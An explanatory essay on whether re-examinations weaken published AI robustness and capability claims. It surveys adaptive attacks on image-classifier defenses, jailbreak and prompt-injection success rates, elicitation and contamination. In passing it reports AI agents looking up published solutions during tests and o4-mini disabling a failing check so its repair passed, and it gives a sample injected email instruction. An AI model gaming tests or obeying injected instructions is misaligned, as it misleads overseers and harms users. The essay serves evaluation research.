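# Do independent re-examinations weaken published claims about AI robustness and capability?

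## What is claimed, and what it means to re-examine it

Researchers and companies that build AI systems publish figures about them, such as how many pictures a program still labels correctly after someone has tampered with them, how often a chatbot complies with a user who wants to misuse it, and how many exam questions a model gets right. A re-examination is any later test of such a claim by people who did not make it, and it often produces a different figure.

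In 2019, Wang and Zhang published a defense for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. It was a way of training a classifier so that small malicious changes to a picture would not fool it. They reported that the classifier still labeled 66.9% of photographs correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a more varied set of attacks against it and found that it labeled 26.93% correctly. On unaltered photographs, it labeled 92.82% correctly.

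A forty-point fall is enormous, but it is harder to say whether it is typical. That depends on the kind of claim and how it was checked.

### Four kinds of claim

The 66.9% figure is a *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs a classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit. An altered input that causes a mistake is called an *adversarial example*. For instance, an attacker might change the pixels in a photograph of a cat so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it "truck".

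*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. An altered version x′ of an input x is adversarial if the classifier gets x′ wrong and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures distance and ε is a set limit. For the Wang and Zhang defense the limit was 8/255, so no color value of any pixel could change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no such x′ exists. Nobody can try every x′, so testers report the share for which their own attack failed to find one. On a given set of inputs, that share is always at least as high as the true robust accuracy. Random sampling does not solve this problem. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a system that fails once in a billion.

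The limit ε is one part of a *threat model*, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, what it may change and what resources it has. For example, a threat model might state that the attacker has a full copy of the classifier and may shift every pixel by up to 8 steps. Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can replace the picture.

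For language models, the usual figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack makes a model do what its defense exists to prevent, so a lower rate is better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two problems by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a *jailbreak*, users get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting a request for criminal advice as fiction. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider diverts the model from its user's task by hiding an instruction in material the model reads. For example, an email that an assistant is summarizing might contain a line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls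 this hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for a wider class of attacks.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were used. A *static attack set* is a fixed list of attacks, written before the defense existed and reused to test it. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Prompt sandwiching, for example, is a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Nasr and colleagues tested it and one similar defense against a static set and found attack success rates as low as 1%. When they used a search program to adapt the attacks to each defense, the rate rose above 95% for both.

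A *test score* is the share of questions or tasks a model gets right, and a *self-reported score* is one that the model's developer measured and published. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark (a standard test) as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The score is only the match rate, though people mostly care about the phenomenon.

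Several things can change that rate without changing the model's ability. One is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a set of short programming problems rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. Another is the *harness*, the software and settings that put test questions to a model and mark its answers. The same paper reports that Meta's Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on a well-known multiple-choice exam under one harness than under two others, because of very small differences in question layout. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices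 as only beginning to emerge.

Results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools, attempts and computing time, to bring out what a model can do. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that evaluators who skip this work may significantly underestimate a model. It found that raising a model's budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and that around 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million. An average score also differs from a best case. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the upper bound as what an agent achieves with enough resources to get past incidental obstacles, such as a website's check that its visitor is human. A person can step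 in to clear such obstacles in a handful of trials, but doing so across hundreds of tasks is impractical.

The remaining kind of claim is a *gain over an earlier method*, meaning that a new technique beats an old one by some number of points. The gain is a difference between two measurements, so an error in either one can distort it, and the measurement of the old method is usually the neglected one. Leech and colleagues give the launch of Gemini as an example. Google compared Gemini's score on GSM8K, which came from a majority vote over 32 attempts, with a score for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo that came from a prompt with five worked examples. Both scores may be accurate, but the gap between them reflects the difference in procedures as well as any difference between the models.

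### Four kinds of re-examination

The simplest check is to *re-run the same test*. This can reveal a slip in the original run or a score that depends on one harness, but not a fault in the test itself, which the re-run repeats. A contaminated model will also do just as well the second time. Small differences between two runs may be noise. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Leech and colleagues note that the gap between the best and worst of ten runs can reach 10%. With commercial models, the product behind a name may have changed, so a re-run that disagrees with the original may be testing a different system. Leech and colleagues also cite a collection of 63 commercial AI services, more than 60% of which changed substantially in performance over time.

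*Attacking harder* works differently, since a single adversarial example proves that a defense fails on that input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defense that combined several classifiers and had a reported accuracy of 48.4% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size lowered that to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps lowered it to 20%, running it for 250 steps to 10%, and trying three times on each picture to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture that the classifier already gets wrong and works back toward the original, lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it on the remaining pictures lowered it to 0%. Most of the drop came from adjusting the original attack and running it for longer, and a tester who stopped at 250 steps would have published 10% in good faith.

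A successful attack proves that the published robustness figure was too high, but a failed one proves little because it only leaves the existing upper bound in place. The attack must also stay within the threat model. If a defense paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size under one distance measure, an attack that is small under another measure may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break because nobody claimed robustness to it. In harder elicitation, which tests capability claims, the tester looks for a model's best performance instead of its worst, so stopping early makes the model look weaker than it is.

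Somebody who suspects that a model has seen a test's answers can write new questions, which did not exist when the model was trained. If the score holds up, contamination contributed little to the original score. If it falls, there are at least two possible explanations: contamination raised the original score, or the new questions are harder. Telling these apart requires a separate check on difficulty, such as comparing how people do on both sets. Keeping questions secret serves the same purpose as writing new ones. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a volunteer testing program that planned to start in summer 2026, scores models on data their developers have not seen, but it warns users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

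One can also *audit the test* by reading the questions, checking the answer key, and looking at how the marking works and what the model did to earn its marks. Leech and colleagues report errors in more than 9% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and in 57% of its virology section. Errors like these can lower a good model's score by marking correct answers wrong. CAISI searched its own records of AI agents and found that some had looked up published solutions to hacking challenges during the test. CAISI distinguishes this from contamination of the training data because it can happen with questions newer than the model. It also found a few cases in which agents satisfied the automatic marking without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software faults, OpenAI's o4-mini did this on 5 of 498 tasks, and four other models never did. A finding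 like that mostly supports the score. An audit cannot by itself supply a corrected score, because that requires fixing the test and marking the answers again.

### What "systematically weaken" would mean

To say that re-examination systematically weakens published claims, we need to know what share of claims were weakened and how large the revisions were. Neither figure means much unless the cases came from a defined list of claims, preferably one fixed before anyone knew the results.

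Re-examination can weaken most of a group of claims without weakening most of them by much. Croce and Hein tested 25 classifiers on the same photographs and under the same 8/255 limit as the Wang and Zhang defense. Robust accuracy fell for 24 of them, but the median fall was only about 4 points. The forty-point fall at the start of this section was the largest of the 25 and about ten times the median, so it is a poor guide to the others.

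A collection of famous failures doesn't show how often claims fail. Ten failures could come from twelve claims or from a thousand, and because people publish and remember failures, the collection grows either way. Leech and colleagues list 44 ways a reported result can mislead. They prove that these problems exist but are careful not to estimate how common they are.

Some re-examinations do select from a proper list of published work, though the lists vary in quality. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the main conferences and used keywords and stated criteria to select 445 benchmarks. Croce and Hein drew on defense papers from recent conferences, but several researchers did not answer their requests or could not supply a model or code, so nobody knows how those defenses would have fared. Nasr and colleagues picked 12 defenses to cover a wide range of techniques, which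 is a sensible way to test whether any common technique holds up but gives a poor estimate of the fraction of all published defenses that would fail.

### Three outcomes

A lower figure on re-examination can mean three things, which people often run together.

A re-examination can show that the original number was wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) traces one such error to the evaluation code. The classifier contained layers that rescale signals using running statistics, and the code kept updating those statistics during the test, so the model behaved differently under attack. With an improved evaluation, robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

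*The number was right but was misread.* The Wang and Zhang figure probably belongs here. One of the four attacks that Croce and Hein used, run alone, left 69.62% of the photographs correctly labeled, slightly more than the published 66.9%. The published figure therefore looks like a fair record of what one type of attack achieves, but it was mistakenly read as covering every attack within the limit. Test scores can be misread in a similar way. In one of the CAISI cases, the task was to repair a program in which a built-in check kept failing, and o4-mini disabled the check. The program then passed the automatic tests, so the score was correct by the test's rules, but the fault remained. Overbroad wording causes the same problem on a larger scale. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) estimate in *Frontier Lag* that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating language models state their conclusions about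 "AI" in general, when the experiments covered particular models.

*Circumstances have changed since the claim was made.* Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. The typical paper tested a model that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor note that testing a weaker model does not make a paper's findings false. If a paper reports that a small, cheap model fails at medical diagnosis, and a newer model then succeeds, the finding about the small model still stands. Counting such cases as refutations would inflate the number of refuted claims.

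A defense broken by an attack invented years later is a different case. If the attack keeps to the original threat model, the adversarial examples it finds were within the limit all along, so the published figure was too high when it appeared.

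## Why revisions might run in one direction

A stronger attack can only correct a robust accuracy figure downward. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy and would hold even if every researcher were careful and honest. The other reasons to expect downward revisions concern which results people publish and which they re-examine. These reasons apply to more kinds of claim, but they only make downward revisions more likely.

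### Bounds that move one way

To write true robust accuracy as a formula, let c(x′) be 1 if the classifier labels the altered input x′ correctly and 0 if it does not. The worst permitted alteration decides the result for each photograph, so over n photographs the formula is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ min c(x′), with the minimum over every x′ for which D(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε.

Since computing this minimum exactly is intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, testers run a finite set of attacks, A. Each attack a turns a photograph x into an altered version a(x), and the tester measures

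R_A = (1/n) Σᵢ min c(a(xᵢ)), with the minimum over the attacks a in A.

The attacks in A reach only some of the permitted alterations, so R ≤ R_A. Adding another valid attack to A can lower R_A or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

Because the minimum is inside the sum, each photograph is scored by the attack that works best on it. Suppose ten attacks each fool a classifier on a different tenth of the photographs. Each attack alone leaves 90% accuracy, so a paper that reports the worst of the ten results will report 90%. But an attacker who picks the best attack for each photograph leaves 0%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, warned that the usual practice of reporting only the strongest single attack can understate the true error rate by an amount that approaches 100% as the number of attacks grows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends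 scoring each image by the best attack on it.

The one-way rule holds only if the re-examiner tests the same model on the same inputs, stays within the threat model and keeps the earlier attacks in the set. Replacing the old attack with a new one can give a higher robust accuracy. The attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) often found lower robust accuracy than competing attacks, but sometimes its figure was higher, by up to 5 points. A higher figure like this is not evidence that the classifier is more robust, because the adversarial examples found by the other attacks still exist.

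So the number of defenses that lost accuracy on re-examination is not very informative. Croce and Hein found lower accuracy in 24 of 25 cases, which is close to what one would expect mathematically from a stronger set of attacks. The sizes of the drops are more informative because they show how loose the original bounds were.

Researchers can check for looseness without inventing a better attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes modifying the defense so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then running the original attack on the modified version. If the attack can't find them, its failure against the real defense is weak evidence that the defense works. Even if the attack passes this check, its failure against the real defense doesn't prove that the defense works.

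Some defenses come with a mathematical proof that accuracy cannot fall below a certain level. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, notes that such proofs give lower bounds on robustness. If the proof is correct, no later attack within the threat model can push accuracy below the bound, and a better proof can only raise it. Robustness figures measured by attack fall as stronger attacks are found, so readers need to know which method produced a figure.

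The highest success rate that any permitted attack can reach is at least as high as the rate that the tested attacks reached. But if a claim covers only a fixed set of attacks, the success rate on that set is an ordinary average, which a re-run could raise or lower.

The claim that a model *cannot* do something has the same form as a robustness claim, turned upside down. Let s(e) be a model's true success rate at a task when an evaluator uses elicitation method e. The model's capability within a given budget is

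C = max s(e), with the maximum over every method e that the budget allows.

An evaluator tries some smaller set of methods, T, and finds

C_T = max s(e), with the maximum over the methods e in T.

The highest capability found with the methods tried so far, C_T, can't exceed the model's true capability, C, and trying more methods can only raise C_T. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was optimal. In their main example, the same model's success rate at exploiting one type of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% when other researchers gave it better tools. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that on certain tasks elicitation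 changed results much more than switching between model versions did.

Two things can break this rule. The estimate comes down if a success turns out not to be genuine, for instance because the model looked up the answer. Evaluators also have only a noisy measurement of s(e), so if they try fifty prompts on a small test and keep the best result, part of that score is due to luck.

A re-examination can weaken a published claim by finding that a system is less robust than its defenders said, or more capable than its doubters said. Counting both results simply as "weakened claims" would mix evidence of poor robustness with evidence of ability.

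An ordinary test score has no minimum or maximum in it. It is the average

S = (1/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ)

over questions put to the model under fixed settings. To estimate an average, Carlini and colleagues note, it is often enough to sample a few hundred cases and take the mean. Chance error in a mean is as likely to be positive as negative. If re-examinations of test scores mostly point down, something other than the form of the claim must be responsible.

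### The winner's curse

One candidate is selection. Suppose a new training method really does raise test scores by 1 point, and measurements of the gain have a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1 point. Two methods that each score about 80% on the same 3,200 questions would produce roughly that much error if their mistakes were unrelated. Now suppose that many teams measure the gain and only those that find more than 2 points publish. About 16% of teams will publish, and the average gain they report will be

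1 + φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 1 + 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 2.5 points,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Every team measured correctly and told the truth, and the published average is still two and a half times the real gain.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The relative exaggeration is greatest when the true effect is small compared with the noise. With a true gain of 4 points in the same example, nearly every team would clear the threshold and the published average would be about 4.06. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that the relative exaggeration shrinks as a study's *power* rises. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect as statistically significant, which means far enough from zero that luck alone would rarely produce it. *A Practical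 Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin in which studies had only 6% power. The significant results overstated the true effect 9.7 times on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

Selection can also happen inside a single team. If researchers try ten equally good settings and report the best result, it will exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average. With 10,000 settings, the excess would be about 3.9 standard errors. Equally good settings are the worst case, because if some really are better than others, part of the best one's lead is real. Leech and colleagues describe a case in which choosing the best of 10,000 random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training) produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, a standard image test. They also point out that machine learning researchers have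 to certify their own record-breaking results and usually can't publish negative ones, so the pressure toward this sort of selection is strong.

A reader can correct for the curse by pulling a surprising result back toward what was plausible beforehand, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the general form of van Zwet and Cator's formula, the best estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + se²)] × (b − m),

where b is the observed gain, se is its standard error, m is the average true gain for methods of this type and τ is the spread of true gains around that average. (Their own version sets m to zero.) For an observed gain of 3 points, a prior mean of 0.5, and a spread and standard error of 1 each, the weight in brackets is one half. The estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 points. A more precise experiment earns more trust: if the standard error were 0.5, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 2.5.

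This works because the formula gives the average true gain among all methods that showed a gain of 3. If the decision to publish depends only on the observed figure, the published methods with a gain of 3 are no different from the unpublished ones, so selective publication adds no further bias. But the formula depends on accurate values of m and τ, which in machine learning are often guesses. It also does not account for unreported retries. If the 3 points were the best result from ten equally good settings, the same assumptions would give a true gain of about 1.2 instead of 1.75.

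### Declining estimates without declining effects

Selection for significant results makes most re-runs come out lower than the originals, and people easily read that as a sign that the original effects were not real. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (Hung and Fithian, 2019) examines this inference using the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, in which several hundred psychologists repeated 100 studies from three leading journals. The estimated effect was smaller in 83% of the repeats. But 91 of the 100 original results were statistically significant, partly because journals prefer such results and partly because the teams tended to pick a significant finding to repeat.

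Hung and Fithian simulated pairs of studies, an original and a repeat, that measured the same true effect with the same precision. The one distortion was that a pair entered the data only if the original result was significant. When the true effect was small, the share of pairs in which the repeat gave a lower estimate easily exceeded 83%.

The same is true of the training method from the previous example. If independent teams re-ran every published result exactly, about 92% of the re-runs would show a smaller gain than the original, even though the method works as well as before. When a team reports the best of ten equally good settings, a fresh run has only a one in eleven chance of beating all ten, so it will usually come out lower.

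The psychology effects may still have declined. Using the 46 pairs of studies that suited the method, and adjusting for selection, Hung and Fithian estimated that at least 35% of the true effects had declined. The 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 100%, so the data are compatible with nearly any answer. Hung and Fithian do insist that 83% is not a reasonable estimate of the share of true effects that shrank.

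In AI, too, selection alone could explain a tally in which nine out of ten re-examined scores fell. Comparing the average fall with the fall that selection predicts is more useful. In the example, re-runs should average 1 point, against a published 2.5. If they averaged zero, luck and selective publishing would not fully explain the fall, and the next explanations to check would be contamination, coding mistakes or a badly tuned baseline.

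Publishing every result would not solve the problem either. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) shows that replication rates are calculated only from significant original results, and that this restriction alone inflates those results. In machine learning, people will mostly re-examine results that looked impressive, even if the dull ones are freely available.

### How other fields have fared

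Psychology and the social sciences have the best data on what happens when outsiders repeat published work. *The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) collects the main results. In one psychology project, 97% of the original results were statistically significant but only 36% of the repeats were, and the repeated effects were about half the size on average. In a larger project covering 54 social and behavioral science journals, 151 of 274 repeats (55.1%) gave a significant result in the original direction. In laboratory cancer research, the median repeated effect was 85% smaller than the original. Positive findings held up 40% of the time and null findings 80% of the time, as the winner's curse predicts, although there were only 15 null findings.

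These rates depend heavily on the definition of success. When the researchers in the 274-claim project applied thirteen other measures to a single set of studies, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A single "replication rate" for AI claims would probably depend just as heavily on the definition used.

Replication rates also depend on whether researchers rerun the original analysis or collect new data. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and many co-authors, 2024) checked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible computationally, although about 25% of the studies had coding errors beyond minor problems such as missing packages. This kind of check is the closest equivalent to rerunning an AI test with the developer's own code. The much lower rates in psychology came from collecting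 new data. Neither set of rates carries over directly to AI, because a benchmark run needs no human subjects and can be repeated thousands of times, and a defense, unlike a psychological effect, faces opponents who are trying to make it fail.

### Which claims get re-examined

Re-examiners don't pick targets at random. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes attacking a defense whose published results were visibly impossible. Its paper reported over 60% accuracy on pictures of handwritten digits when an attacker could shift each pixel by half the range from black to white. Such an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid gray square, so no classifier could get more than about 10% right across ten digits. Changing one line of the evaluation code brought the accuracy to 0%. Carlini remarks that defenses with such visible flaws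 are usually easy to break. He counts over 30 published defenses and a dozen or so unpublished ones that he has broken, but doesn't say how many he tried and failed to break.

Suppose 20 of 100 defenses are badly overstated, and a skilled attacker picks the ten that look most doubtful to test. Perhaps eight of them fail. If the attacker doesn't write up the other two, the literature will show eight breaks in eight attempts, even though only one in five of the 100 defenses was badly overstated. All eight breaks are valid, but the 100% success rate is not a usable estimate for the other 90 defenses.

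Some re-examiners guard against part of this. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covers thirteen defenses accepted at leading conferences, each illustrating a distinct idea. It reports on every defense initially chosen, so its tally of thirteen breaks leaves out no failed attacks. The selection was less strict. Carlini (2020) says in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that he and his co-authors studied defenses that "looked interesting", and when they expected two to fail in the same situations, they included only one. Each of the main machine learning conferences was then receiving fifty to a hundred defense papers, so thirteen breaks out of thirteen are strong evidence of a widespread problem but not an estimate of its rate.

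The need for working code further limits which defenses can be re-examined. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a collection of defenses for automated attack, started with 211 varied defense papers that had public code and could reproduce only 46 of them. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Researchers who release working code may also be more careful evaluators, in which case the defenses that can't be tested would do worse than those that have been.

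Evidence on unpublished failed attacks is thinner, and most of it is indirect. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a position paper, argues that a surprising vulnerability is easier to present and judge as a contribution than a gradual improvement in security. A defense paper must claim that its method withstood every attack tried, and someone may overturn that claim later. A paper reporting a failed attack could be overturned in the same way. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many failed attacks go unpublished.

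Berinsky, Druckman and Yamamoto (2020), in *Publication Biases in Replication Studies*, gave political science professors descriptions of hypothetical studies to see which results were more likely to be published. They found a "gotcha bias", in which a replication that contradicts the original is more likely to be published than one that agrees with it. This bias was notably smaller than the ordinary preference for significant results. If AI research resembles political science in this respect, publication bias in original claims distorts the record more than publication bias in re-examinations does. The gotcha bias may well be stronger in security research, because breaking things is a recognized achievement there.

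Defense researchers face the opposite incentive because, as Carlini points out, people who spend six months on a defense and then break it have nothing to publish. Published defenses are therefore partly those that their creators attacked least effectively. This is a version of the winner's curse, but larger test sets would not fix it because the error comes from weak attacks rather than noise.

Re-examiners can also make errors that favor their own conclusions. Leech and colleagues mention papers that debunked AI capabilities while quietly testing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 instead of the stronger GPT-4. This kind of downward revision reflects the choice of model more than any flaw in the original claim.

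The table shows which way each argument predicts that a re-examination will move the published figure.

| Kind of claim | Logic of bounds | Selection of what gets published | Selection by re-examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy measured by attacks | Down or unchanged | Down | Down |
| Highest attack success rate against a defense | Up or unchanged | Up | Up |
| "The model cannot do X" | Up or unchanged, if successes are genuine | Up, if striking failures are easier to publish | Up, if surprising successes are easier to publish |
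| Ordinary test score | No prediction | Down | Down, if they pick suspiciously high scores |
| Gain over an earlier method | No prediction | Down, most sharply for small gains and noisy tests | Down, if they pick suspiciously large gains |

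## Stronger attacks on defenses for image classifiers

Image classifiers have the longest history of re-examined AI claims, and researchers have been breaking one another's defenses for them, many at a time, since 2017. A stronger attack can only lower a defense's measured accuracy under attack or leave it unchanged, so the useful evidence is how far accuracy fell and which defenses kept most of their claimed accuracy.

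### Ten detectors in 2017

A defense can try to detect and reject altered pictures instead of labeling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers of the previous year and broke them all.

A detector relies on a property that altered pictures have and natural ones lack. An attack searches for a picture that raises a *loss function*, a number that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Carlini and Wagner designed a new loss function for each detector, so that the search favored pictures that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Many of the detectors failed even against an attacker who didn't know they existed. The properties that researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples turned out to be side effects of particular attacks.

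Ten out of ten is a striking result, but the sample covers one family of ideas over about a year.

### Nine defenses from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, came much closer to a census than the previous study. It examined all the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, except two with mathematical proofs and one that claimed security only against an attacker without full access to the classifier. That left nine papers, all arguing for robustness against an attacker with full access, although one of the methods was not meant as a defense. The new attacks broke six completely and one partly, while the claims of the other two stood.

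The seven failures had a common cause. Most attacks follow the *gradient*, the list of slopes that shows how a small change to each pixel would change the loss. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ))

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, η is the step size, and P moves any pixel beyond the limit ε back to that limit. If the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, the attack makes little or no progress. The classifier then looks robust, although adversarial examples still exist and a better search would find them. Athalye and his co-authors used the term *obfuscated gradients* for designs that cause this and described three ways it happens.

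A defense can disrupt the gradient by including a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As the color changes, the code stays fixed and then jumps at the next level, so its slope is zero between jumps. The new attack ran the classifier with the real encoding but calculated slopes from a smooth approximation of it.

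Randomness can also make the gradient unreliable. One defense randomly resized each picture and padded its edges, so a gradient calculated for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. Its designers dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and his co-authors succeeded by averaging the gradient over many choices.

The third cause is a very long computation, as in PixelDefend, which uses a second neural network to clean each picture before classifying it. Calculating the gradient through all those steps means multiplying many slopes together, and the product can shrink almost to zero or grow extremely large. The attackers replaced the slope of the cleaning step with a simple approximation.

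| Defense | Pictures | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

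The attackers only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the nearest one that an image-generating network can produce. In principle they could defeat a perfect version of it every time, but imperfections in the real version disrupted the attack, which succeeded on only 45% of pictures.

Some of the original papers contained evidence of the problem. An attacker with full access can do anything that a less informed attacker can, so full access should never produce a weaker attack. Yet the thermometer paper reported that adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack with full access left it at 80%. Athalye and his co-authors listed other signs of a faulty attack. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image should always succeed.

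Seven out of nine is the best available estimate of the field's failure rate at that time, because the conference fixed the list of defenses before anyone attacked them. But the list is small. If the nine were a random draw from all defenses of the period, the result would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere between about 40% and 97%.

### Thirteen defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

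The obvious remedy was for designers to attack their own defenses with full knowledge of how those defenses worked. Almost no papers in the 2017 study did this, but about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, tested whether the change had helped. All thirteen defenses it examined still lost a substantial part of their claimed robustness.

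The attackers needed no new techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. Many of those papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, obstructed gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values survive, so the loss jumps and its gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. The designers ran PGD for 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for the stronger version of their defense. Tramèr and his co-authors averaged the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to the picture, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

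Another defense was a detector that added random noise to a picture and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted suspiciously. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Such a detector easily catches standard attacks because they produce pictures that make the classifier abnormally confident or abnormally unsure. The new attack instead tried to give the altered picture the same scores as an ordinary picture from another class. Once the attackers also averaged over the noise, every altered picture fooled the classifier. The detector flagged none of them, though it did flag some unaltered pictures.

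Simple mistakes also weakened attacks. In one evaluation, the designers' version of PGD left out the sign operation in the formula above. When the classifier was sure about a picture, the raw gradient could be 0.00001 or smaller, so the attack barely changed the picture.

The strongest of the thirteen defenses trained a separate detector for each class. Tramèr and his co-authors thought its designers had done everything right and at first expected it to survive. The only flaw they found was in the objective of the original attack. An altered picture of a cat only has to pass the detector for one wrong class, such as "dog", but the attack on one version of the defense tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors at once, which used up the small amount of pixel change it was allowed. Targeting one class at a time cut that version's accuracy from 30% to 11%. A similar correction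 cut a second version's accuracy from 55% to 37%, where it seemed to settle, since doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered it by only about one more point. The defense did work, but its reported accuracy was too high, and it ended up slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training (training on altered pictures).

The team sent its findings to the designers of all thirteen defenses. Twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked and the thirteenth did not reply.

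### The same four attacks on 49 models

Hand-built attacks take expert time, and a sample of thirteen deliberately varied defenses is weak evidence about the typical one. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack instead applies the same four attacks to every classifier without adjustment, so the result doesn't depend on the tester's skill or patience. Later in 2020, Croce and others built RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses based on this kind of standardized test.

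Part of the design addresses a fault in the usual loss function, cross-entropy. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right class scores 200 above the runner-up, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The computer's usual number format can't represent a number that small, so it is rounded to zero, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD stops. Dividing every score by 100 shrinks the gap to 2 and gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%, which produce a usable gradient. The division doesn't change the order of the scores, so the classifier labels every picture as before, and its measured robustness changes while its actual robustness stays the same.

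Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 classifier by dividing its scores by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original scores almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Simply rescaling the scores gave a much more accurate estimate. (The classifier's designers had not fallen into this trap. They reported 43.17%, and the full AutoAttack found 40.22%.) As a general fix, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack uses a loss that ignores scale:

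loss = −(z_right − z_best wrong) / (z₁ − z₃)

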